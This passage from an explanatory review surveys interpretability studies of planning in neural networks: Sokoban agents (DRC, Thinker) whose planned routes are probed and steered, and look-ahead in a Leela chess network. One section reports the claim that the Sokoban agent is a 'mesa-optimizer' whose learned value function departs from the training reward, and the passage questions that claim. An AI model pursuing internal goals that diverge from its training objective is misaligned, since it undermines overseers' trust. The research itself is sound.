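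The other test lets the agent wait with a smaller penalty than walking. The original agent could only move up, down, left or right, so it had to walk to pass the time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could also do nothing, for a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points. When the penalty was smaller, the agents more often did nothing instead of walking in circles, but the total time they spent on both stayed about the same. This suggests that most pacing is a way of waiting. But an agent would choose the smaller penalty whatever its reason for waiting, so the test does not show why the agents wait.

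Forced thinking steps provide better evidence on that point. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the original agent think for six steps at the start, about 75% of its early cycles disappeared. They also made the agent think when it was about to begin a cycle, replacing the cycle with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, about the length of a typical solution. The extra time therefore seems to help the agent more than the movement does.

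### Thinker, an agent with a model to consult

With the DRC, researchers have to infer what happens during the extra time. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) built an agent whose thinking they can observe directly. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned world model, which predicts the next board and the reward. At each imaginary step, it chooses a move to try and decides whether to return to the current position, which it must do after five moves.

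The agent learns how to search through an ordinary reward-based algorithm, which trains its imaginary moves along with its real ones. An additional reward for imagining good sequences made little difference. To help it, the agent receives the average result, the best result and the number of visits for each move it has tried, which are much the same statistics that MCTS uses. It also sees the suggestions and value estimates of a *base policy*, a network that learns to imitate the agent's real moves. When Chung and colleagues removed most of these statistics as well as the agent's memory, it failed to learn to plan.

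After 50 million steps of training, Thinker solved 95% of ordinary Sokoban levels, while the same learning algorithm without the model solved 57%. Thinker learned to abandon an imagined sequence of moves when it led to an irreversible mistake, and otherwise tended to follow one sequence as far as it could. With the same learned model, MCTS needed 1,280 simulations per move to match Thinker. When Chung and colleagues replaced the imagined moves with random ones, performance fell sharply, so the agent's choice of which futures to examine affects how well it plays.

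At the same point in training, Guez and colleagues' DRC had solved 93%. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) classes Thinker as an explicit planner and the DRC as an implicit one, but their success rates are almost the same. We therefore cannot tell from a high Sokoban score whether an agent examines possible futures.

Thinker is another case of distillation, because its base policy can play without planning. On 57 Atari games, where 100% is human performance, the median score was 261% for the full agent, 160% for the base policy, and 102% for the learning algorithm without a model. Imitating the planner therefore produced a better policy than learning from reward alone, but the agent still did better when it planned at each move.

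Thinker's main disadvantage is the amount of computation it needs. Training it on Sokoban took seven days, compared with two for a DRC on the same machine. It also thinks for the same number of steps before every move. Hanna and Corrado (2025) point out in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* that it learns how to think but not when. A DRC that paces on some levels but not others has apparently learned something about when to think.

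### Other reasons that time might help

These results do not establish that the DRC plans. Extra time may instead help the network perceive the board. Each layer passes detailed information only between neighbouring squares, so a network with few layers may need several steps to relate a box to a distant wall.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) examined how much carrying computation between steps matters. They trained similar networks with and without memory, gave them about the same amount of computation per move, and varied the number of layers. The table shows the share of 1,000 test levels that their largest networks solved.

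| Layers | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

Memory greatly improved shallow networks but did not improve 16-layer ones, perhaps because deep recurrent networks are harder to train. Time and depth can therefore partly replace each other, as expected if the network spreads one long computation over several moves. But these results do not show what the network is computing. A one-layer network without memory may fail mostly because it cannot relate distant parts of the board, which is a problem of perception.

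This explanation fits the DRC(3,3) less well. With nine layer updates per step, it can already pass information across the 8×8 playing area before its first move, yet it still benefits from six more steps. It might need them to trace a long, winding route one square at a time, but this version of the sceptic's explanation starts to resemble planning.

Extra time might also help because the network's memory is empty at the start of a level. During training, the agent made most of its decisions with a memory that earlier steps had filled, so it may play better once its memory has filled. This would explain why a few steps give most of the benefit and why very long waits can do harm, since the agent rarely stood still for long in training. The plain LSTM also starts with an empty memory and did not improve, which counts against this explanation, but it was a much weaker player and so not an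 ideal comparison.

Hanna and Corrado's theory suggests a third possibility. They model an agent that can take either a real action or a *thought action*, which changes only its internal state. Thinking delays the reward, so a perfect policy would never do it. For an imperfect agent in situation $s$ with internal state $\tau$, training selects a thought that leads to internal state $\tau'$ only if

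$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > v(s,\tau),$$

where $v$ is the reward the agent can expect and $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the discount for a delay of one step.

Their example is a corridor with a reward at the right-hand end. In one internal state the agent always walks left, and in the other it always walks right. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent is five moves from the reward in the wrong internal state. If it acts without thinking, it walks left and gets nothing. If it first takes a thought action and then walks right, the reward is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. After one round of learning, the agent switches its internal state before it walks. After ten rounds, it walks right without thinking, which is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Thinking helped in the early rounds without any prediction, because it gave the agent access to a better habit that it already had.

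The DRC could contain something similar, such as a hasty way of playing and a more careful one that takes over after a few steps. A single switch of this kind would not explain why levels with longer solutions need more thinking steps, but that pattern appears only in the larger network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the smaller network, DRC(1,1), also paces and benefits from extra time, yet the levels it solves with more thinking steps do not have longer solutions. A single switch therefore remains quite a plausible explanation for the smaller network.

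The DRC meets the thinking-time criterion whichever of these explanations is right, because its decisions improve with more computation while its weights stay fixed. Whether it meets the simulation criterion depends on what happens during the extra steps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether these agents really plan or only apply complex learned heuristics. A network might predict where each box will go, detect a conflict and change the route. It might instead apply many local rules, such as "do not fill this target while that corridor is in use", until its preferences stop changing. Either process could produce pacing before a risky push, better moves after a delay and fewer boxes placed too early, so researchers need probes and causal interventions to tell them apart.

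## Looking inside agents that solve Sokoban

The DRC's memory is a grid that lines up with the board, which makes the DRC easier to inspect than most networks. In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, each of the three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. If the agent plans, some of these numbers should encode moves it has not yet made, and changing them should change what it does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tests both predictions on this agent, a DRC(3,3) that solved 97.3% of new levels after 250 million training steps.

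### Reading future moves

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would attach its plans to individual squares. At every step of a game, they gave each square two labels, one for how the agent would next enter it and one for which way the next box to leave it would go. Each label could be up, down, left, right or never.

They then trained probes to predict these labels from the network's memory. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square. For each possible answer $k$, the probe uses 32 weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ to compute the score $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{g}$, and it picks the answer with the highest score. With five possible answers, the probe has 160 weights. That is far too few to solve a Sokoban level, so accurate predictions must rely on something the network has already computed.

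For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, which contains only what is on each square now. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a predicted answer is right with how many of the true cases the probe finds, with 1 being perfect. The scores are averages over the five answers, so a probe cannot do well by always predicting "never", the correct answer for most squares.

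| What the probe receives | How the agent will enter | Which way a box will leave |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Second layer's memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Second layer's memory, 3×3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Adding the neighbouring squares doubles the score on the raw board but barely changes the score on the network's memory. The network therefore seems to store its prediction about each square at that square.

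Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a timed list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They had a much larger probe predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a whole layer's memory. It did only slightly better than a probe on the raw board. The plan therefore looks more like routes drawn on a map than a list of instructions, and the map alone often doesn't show which route the agent will follow first.

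### Plans that develop before the agent moves

If the agent builds its plan gradually, the probes should become more accurate while it waits. Bush and colleagues gave it five thinking steps (15 ticks) at the start of each of 1,000 games, and both predictions improved over that time. This shows that the plan gets closer to what the agent eventually does, which could happen without the plan getting any better. But the agent also solves more levels when it has this extra time.

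Hand-built levels show the purpose of thinking time more clearly. Each level has a box next to a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward, but it seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, respectively.

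The delay grows with the length of the corridor, which should not happen if extra time only switched the agent from a hasty habit to a careful one. The timing does not rule out every local rule, because a simple signal that the corridor was still needed would also take longer to travel down a longer corridor. However, the probes indicate that a route spreads along the corridor, rather than just a simple signal. In the 14-square corridors, the agent's planned path grew backward from the far end. When the path reached the entrance, the plan for the near box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way.

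Bush and colleagues also collected examples in which the agent seemed to evaluate its plans. In one, the agent at first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut it off from another box. Within two steps of play, it had switched to a longer route. In another, the agent planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of them could not reach any other target, and the agent soon planned to push the other box elsewhere.

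They also changed the walls during play. When they blocked a planned route, the agent found another in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five. They suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for alternatives. These examples show that the agent can replan, but they are too few to show how often it does.

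### Steering the agent

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into its memory. The weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ that a probe uses to detect an answer also give a direction in which to push the memory:

$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{w}_k$$

For example, adding the weights for "left" to the memory at a square makes that memory more like the memory at a square with a planned move to the left.

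The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers added the vector for "never" at the squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

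| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

At the third layer, the random vectors' success rate in redirecting the agent varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Some of them must have worked quite often, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance along the short path can drive the agent off it. The third-layer box results are more convincing because random vectors almost never produced the long route for boxes.

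In an experiment that bears more directly on evaluation, Bush and colleagues built 200 further corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking time. At the corridor's entrance, they added a step into the corridor to the agent's planned route. They left the plan for the box alone, but the agent often moved the box out of the way and solved the level. Changing the agent's route had changed the conflicting plan for the box. The edit worked well at the second layer but much less well at the third, where editing the box's route directly worked better. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects such conflicts at the second layer or just after it.

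The plans also appear during training at about the same time as the benefit from extra thinking. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. Copies with more readable plans tended to gain more from five thinking steps on medium levels. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the steering experiments.

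### Harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) pointed out that most of Bush's hand-built levels do not require long-term planning. This is a fair criticism of the steering experiments, but Bush's probe scores come from ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own DRC(3,3), trained for eight times as long, on the hard levels. Their probe for box movements had an F1 score of 0.86 and identified more than 90% of them 50 steps before they happened. A typical level takes about 30 steps to solve, so the plan often covers the whole solution.

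They also used a more precise intervention. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the network's memory at a square and $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's weights for the desired direction, the new memory is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h}).$$

The intervention makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$, and does nothing if the score is already that high. For example, if the score is 4 and $\alpha$ is 30, it adds exactly 26 to the score. Bush's method instead adds the same vector whatever the score was.

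Across 24,000 test cases from hard levels, trying to send a box in a different direction worked 49.3% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent often did not follow a change that would have left a box stuck. They therefore also counted the cases where at least one of the three alternative directions worked, and found that 82.5% did.

These failures could be evidence that the agent evaluates moves, because it rejected ones with bad consequences. But the researchers edited the memory only at the box's current square. The rest of the memory still contained the old plan, which may have overridden the edit. The two explanations are hard to separate without knowing how information passes from one square to the next.

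Changing the agent's own planned path worked 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% at best, compared with 98.8% in Bush's levels. The difference is probably due to the situations tested. In Bush's levels the agent first has to walk some distance to reach the boxes, so it has a real choice of path. In an ordinary game it spends much of its time pushing, and the plan for the box largely determines where the agent goes.

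### Channels and kernels

Probes can show what a network stores but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the network that the 2024 paper had probed. The network's three layers have 32 *channels* each, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that many correspond to moves. For example, a high number in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down.

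Of the 96 channels, 59 were classified as *path channels*, which store the planned movements of the boxes, the agent or both. Some represent roughly the next ten steps, and others, the long-term channels, represent moves further ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the later move stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over. The other 37 channels mostly represent the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

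To test this classification, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute their values from the current board. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

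Directly editing the box and agent channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 88.1% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the best probe. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that correlate with the plan without controlling it.

The network builds routes with *kernels*. A kernel is a small grid of weights, here 3×3, that the network applies at every square of the board to compute the square's new value from its old value and those of the surrounding squares. Some kernels mark a few possible moves next to each box and target. Others extend these marks, so that a planned push to the right produces another on the next square to the right. Separate kernels extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. Other kernels make turns, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight until something blocks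 them.

These kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so they are part of a world model, even though the agent is model-free.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The kernels that extend routes also spread these values back along a route that has reached a dead end. This weakens the route and lets another grow. In one 20×20 level, a route growing backward from the target passed a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative values spread back, and the route took the other branch at the junction. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network's route went straight through the wall.

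They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a planned route was about to fade next to a negative value. Making the value positive preserved the route in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as choosing between routes.

The agent makes that choice through competition between short-term channels for different directions, which inhibit one another on the same square so that the strongest suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one suppressed the other within two steps of play. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active.

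Understanding the kernels also let the researchers fix a failure. The agent had trained only on 10×10 grids, counting the outer walls, and on a 40×40 level its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. The agent solved the level after the researchers multiplied the weights that update its memory by a constant and replaced its final layers, which accept only the original grid size. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably correct.

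### A small level by hand

The following level has one box (B), one target (T) and the player (P). A # is a wall, a dot is open floor, and walls surround the level.

```
     a  b  c  d
1    .  .  .  .
2    P  B  .  .
3    #  .  #  .
4    #  .  #  T
```

The player can push the box right along row 2 and then down column d to the target. It could also walk around to b1 and push the box down, but that single push would leave the box stuck in a dead end and make the level unsolvable.

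The trace below simplifies the network to one "down" channel and one "right" channel and lets routes grow by one square per round. "Down on b3" means a plan to push a box down from b3.

| Round | Starting from the box | Starting from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Down on b2 and right on b2 | Down on d3 |
| 1 | Down on b3 and right on c2 | Down on d2 |
| 2 | Negative value on b4, where the route hits a wall | Right on c2, which joins the two halves of the route |
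| 3 | The negative value spreads to b3 | The completed route gets stronger |
| 4 | The negative value reaches b2 and weakens "down" | The support reaches b2 and strengthens "right" |

The rightward route would also hit a wall past d2, but by then there is a "down" on d2, so the route can turn there. No similar turn appears at b4, which has walls on both sides and below it.

As an invented example of how the competition determines the first push, suppose that "down" and "right" on b2 both start at 1.0. The dead end lowers "down" to 0.5, and the completed route raises "right" to 1.5. If each then subtracts the other's value, "right" ends at 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 and "down" at 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0. The real kernels work in a similar way.

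The agent still has to turn the box's route into its own moves. Other channels shift a copy of the route to the squares where the player must stand, and fill in the walks between pushes. In this example, the player pushes right twice, walks through c1 to d1, and pushes down twice.

A wall three squares beyond the box has therefore affected the first push. The network looked ahead by labelling squares with moves, and each label influenced the labels on neighbouring squares. It never represented the whole board as it would be after a push. This method resembles value iteration more than MCTS.

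### The dispute over search

Bush and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a parallel, bidirectional search, in which the agent extends several routes at once from both ends, evaluates them, and replaces those that will not work.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues were more doubtful that the agent was searching. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They saw the agent plan one route for a box and later switch to another, but found no sign of rival plans existing at the same time.

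They also looked for the values that such a process would compare. A probe on a whole layer's memory explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the network's own estimate of future reward, while probes on single squares explained between 41% and 79%. If the agent were comparing plans, the single-square estimates might differ between routes, but the researchers found no such pattern. They suspected that the whole-layer probe was measuring the number of squares the agent would cross, which almost determines the remaining reward. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search.

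The later work on the circuit settles part of this dispute by showing that the network stores rival routes at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them. The 2024 paper looked for a separate value attached to each plan, whereas the circuit compares the strength of activity in the channels that store the routes.

It is less clear that this strength counts as a value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares it to an estimate of the reward that will follow from an action, because targets strengthen the routes that lead to them and obstacles weaken the routes they block. But in one level the paper describes, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. The researchers wrote both routes into the network's memory, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one because its last, straight segment reached the target with stronger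 activity. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so a planner that compared expected rewards would have chosen the shorter route both times. The network instead appears to favor whichever route connects first. Short routes usually connect first, so a system like this can choose sensibly between plans without calculating the value of each.

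Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. They argue that it has an internal planning process and a learned value function that differs from the training reward by omitting the penalty for each step. The evidence for a planning process is strong, but calling the strength of a route a value function is less justified, because the circuit mostly represents whether a route connects and how strongly.

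The circuit also explains the easier part of Sokoban better than the harder part. The most detailed traces follow one box through a maze, but the game is hard mainly because boxes get in each other's way. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge they cannot explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why a small and apparently irrelevant change to a level can change its plan. Bush's clearest examples of evaluation involve interactions between boxes, such as the agent assigning a box to a different target because another box needs the original one.

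The agent can also fail badly. The 2024 paper shows a level in which the agent never stops trying to put two boxes on the same target. In another level, which has two equally good paths, the agent takes three steps along one, returns to the start and takes the other. A tree search over complete positions would normally avoid both mistakes.

When planning a route for a single box, the agent meets Bush's conditions for planning because it forms a plan, drops it if it leads to a dead end, and acts on the result. It also generates partial plans and selects among them, as the 2024 definition of search requires, but whether it evaluates their outcomes depends on how strictly "evaluate" is defined. For plans involving several boxes, the best evidence is still Bush's examples and interventions, because nobody has traced the circuit that resolves conflicts between boxes.

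### Other networks and other investigators

The circuit seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting weights and found similar path channels and extension kernels in all of them. Most also had the same pattern of competition between directions.

The evidence is thinner for residual networks (ResNets), which have no memory between moves. They are relevant because, like AlphaZero's raw policy, they choose each move in one forward pass. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. Their probes for box routes became more accurate until about the tenth block, and those for the agent's path until about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network plans the boxes' routes before the agent's path. However, it had a complete plan by the tenth block in only two of four example levels.

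Steering this ResNet worked best at the first block, although the probes decoded its plans more accurately at later blocks. Steering also required vectors four times as strong as the originals. Bush and colleagues suggest that the first block drafts a plan that later blocks refine. The mismatch could also mean that the version of the plan the probes decode most accurately is not the one that controls the agent.

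Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) examined a ResNet with nine blocks. A probe on all its layers had an F1 score of 0.845 for box movements and predicted about 80% of them 50 steps ahead. A probe on the best single layer scored only 0.639, so different layers may compute different parts of the plan. The plan did not improve during the game, as expected of a network that starts its computation again at every move. A single forward pass can evidently produce information about a long sequence of future moves, but neither team has traced how a ResNet does this.

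The three papers share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI, so outside confirmation would be valuable. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, describe an experiment that resembles a replication. They gave the Sokoban environment and a trained agent to a group of AI research agents running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They withheld Bush's findings, disabled web access and asked the group whether such an agent forms internal plans. Du and Chung had divided Bush's paper into 11 findings, and the group recovered an average of 8.33 of them (75.8%) over three runs.

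This is not an independent replication, because Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, the setup came from Bush's study, and the score measured agreement with that study's conclusions. The language models may also have learned about the original paper during training, but recall alone probably does not explain the result, since other research systems built on some of the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings. The group did best at finding readable representations of future moves and worse at showing how the agent uses them. It did not rediscover that routes grow from both boxes and targets.

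## Looking inside a chess network

Most of the Sokoban evidence comes from agents that learned from reward alone and carry a memory from one move to the next. To test whether planning survives distillation, researchers need a network that learned to copy a search and chooses each move in a single forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines one such network, a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero's policy network with about 109 million parameters. Leela's developers trained it to reproduce the results of tree searches run with an earlier network. Even without search, it plays far better than most amateurs.

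### Future moves and their squares

The network is a transformer with one token for each square of the board. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each square, and every layer updates all 64 lists. Squares exchange information through *attention heads*. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information one square takes from the other. Each head therefore computes 4,096 weights. With 24 heads in each layer, the whole network computes about 1.5 million. To score a move, the network uses only the final lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

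The last layer stores information about the current move on that move's squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store information about future moves on the squares of those moves. The Sokoban agents similarly store a planned push at the square where it will happen.

The researchers did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, since even a human player can judge many positions at a glance. They therefore started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and kept only those that seemed to need calculation. They discarded any puzzle in which a tiny version of Leela, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to one of the winning side's moves, and any puzzle in which the large network gave less than 50% to one of them. They also required that the tiny network gave the opponent's reply a high probability, so that there was only one plausible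 continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They ask whether the network represents the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move.

### Activation patching

To test whether the network uses information about such future moves, Jenner and colleagues began with a causal intervention called *activation patching*, which has three steps:

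1. Run the network on the real position and record the probability of the winning move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position in which that move no longer wins, and save the numbers at every square and layer.
3. Run it on the real position again, but at one square in one layer, replace the numbers with those from the altered position. Then let the remaining layers continue as usual.

If the winning move becomes much less likely, the network needed the information at that square and layer.

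The altered position has to be chosen carefully, because removing the knight would change the best move for a reason unrelated to looking ahead. The researchers generated a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that made the large network stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network's rating of that move. Such a change probably matters for a reason that simple rules miss.

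In the knight sacrifice, the two input positions differed only on h6, so patching that square had the largest effect in the early layers. In the last layers, the most important square was g6, where the knight lands, because the network reads the move's score from that square. But in the middle layers it was h4, the rook's destination two moves later.

The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect by the drop in the log odds of the winning move, where the log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88. Patching the most important of the other squares, leaving out the first move's target and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55. For a move that starts with a probability of 50%, the log odds are 0, so a drop of 1.88 leaves a probability of

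$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 13\%,$$

while a drop of 0.55 leaves about 37%. The comparison is a strict one, since for every puzzle the researchers picked whichever of the 61 other squares had the largest effect.

### From the rook's square to the knight's

Information about h4 has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. Attention head 12 in layer 12 appears to carry it there. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, this one had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

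They then set that single weight, one of 1.5 million, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Zeroing the single weight had such a large effect only in a minority of puzzles, so either the information usually has other routes as well, or many of the puzzles depend less on it.

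Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the future move. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 have attention patterns that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, a rook head can carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack, including the king's. The researchers tested this on puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move had later consequences. They blocked information from that move's target square only in the heads for the type of piece that would be standing there. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the same information in the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

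Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, the probe estimates the probability that the third move will land on square $y$ as

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) \propto \exp\!\left(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_y$ and $\mathbf{h}_{t_1}$ are the network's lists for the two squares and $U$ and $V$ are learned. Attention heads compute their weights in a similar way, so the probe can extract only what a head could also use. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right 15% of the time, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself.

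### How far the evidence goes

Together, these results meet the simulation criterion in the puzzles tested, since a predicted future move partly determines the present one. The network does this in 15 layers, without recurrence or external search, so Kokotajlo was at least partly right to suggest that a feedforward network might simulate moves internally.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They selected puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, so the results do not show how often the network uses it in ordinary play. They tested only one line of play per puzzle and did not ask whether the network compares lines. They also have no full description of the algorithm.

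The selection also happened to favor puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. In the other 17%, most of the effects were clearly weaker, and the special weight in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of that head's weights combined. The mechanism may therefore be partly specialized for sacrifices.

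A sceptic could also argue that the network has learned many mating patterns, including one with a knight on g6 and a rook that can reach the h-file. Filtering with the tiny network excludes patterns that it could learn, but the large network has about 280 times as many parameters and could store many more. This objection is weaker against the patching results than against a high puzzle score. Even if the network recognises a pattern, it marks the square of a later move and uses that mark to choose the current one. This is look-ahead, though not necessarily a simulation of the board after each move. The Sokoban circuit looked ahead without representing whole future boards.

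### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network and asked how far ahead it looks. Besides Jenner's puzzles, Cruz used about 2,200 puzzles whose solutions take seven moves, counting the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's third after the present one.

Patching the target square of the fifth move usually affected the choice of the first move, but patching that of the seventh had a small effect. A probe could still find the seventh move's square, though only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

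The size of the effect depended on the pattern of squares the moves landed on. Cruz labels each puzzle by its target squares, numbered in order of appearance. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4. Among puzzles with five moves, patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in the 11223 group, a moderate one in 11234 and almost none in 11233. In the 11223 group, the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves somewhere new. In the 11233 group, the player's last move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. This is often a simple recapture, which the network may have little need to compute in advance.

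This pattern was similar whether the last of the three moves was the third, fifth or, less clearly, the seventh. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network applies one general mechanism at several distances into the future, and so would not need to learn separate rules for each. Not every group fits, however. In the 12334 group, the head in layer 12 carried information from the third move's square, while Cruz's hypothesis predicted the fifth move's.

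The network also seems to process checkmates differently from other wins. The head that carried information from h4 to g6 mattered more when the line ended in mate, while another head in the same layer carried more of this kind of information when it did not.

Opponent moves are harder to interpret. Probes identified their squares accurately, but patching those squares had little direct effect unless the player's own moves also used them. A search has to evaluate the opponent's replies, because a plan that ignores the best one can fail. In these puzzles the reply was nearly forced, so the network may not have needed to evaluate it separately. Neither study tested positions where the opponent had several good replies.

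### Two lines at once

Cruz also looked for alternative lines, which help determine whether the network searches. This required puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted a clear continuation after both. The target squares also had to differ so that patching could separate the lines. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

Patching the square of either line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. The network was therefore using information about both lines at the same time. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the groups that Cruz plots contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

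The result does not show that the network compares the two lines. A and B share most of the probability, so anything that weakens B tends to raise A's probability. The result would occur even if each line's third move supported only that line's own first move.

Evidence from BT4, a newer Leela network, suggests that this is mostly how it works. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* breaks BT4's layers down into thousands of simpler units called *features*, which each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as an enemy knight or a square that a bishop controls. The researchers switched off features one at a time to find the 100 that most affected each candidate move. For the two most likely moves in a position, the two sets overlapped by only 7.05% on average. The overlap was 1.63% when BT4 was confident and 8.39% when it was undecided.

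Switching off a feature in one move's set also strongly affected later features in the same set, but had very little effect on features in the other move's set. The network therefore seems to process the candidate moves largely in parallel, until the output turns their scores into probabilities. The network's design explains some of this separation, because it scores each move from that move's own squares.

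Whether this is search depends on the definition. If search means developing several lines, scoring them by where they lead and choosing the best, the network may do a small version of it. But in MCTS, the result of one simulation affects which line the program examines next. None of these studies found anything like that in Leela, and 15 layers would leave little room for it.

The BT4 study also provides an independent check on Jenner's example, using a different method and a different network. Features for a rook attack on h4 are active before the knight moves to g6, and other features carry that information to g6. The result covers only hand-picked positions, and the features are an approximation that may miss up to 40% of the variation in some layers' output.

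Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The distinction may not be sharp, because a network that recognises a pattern at one depth, marks the resulting move, and uses the mark to recognise another pattern would be doing both.

### Reading the network layer by layer

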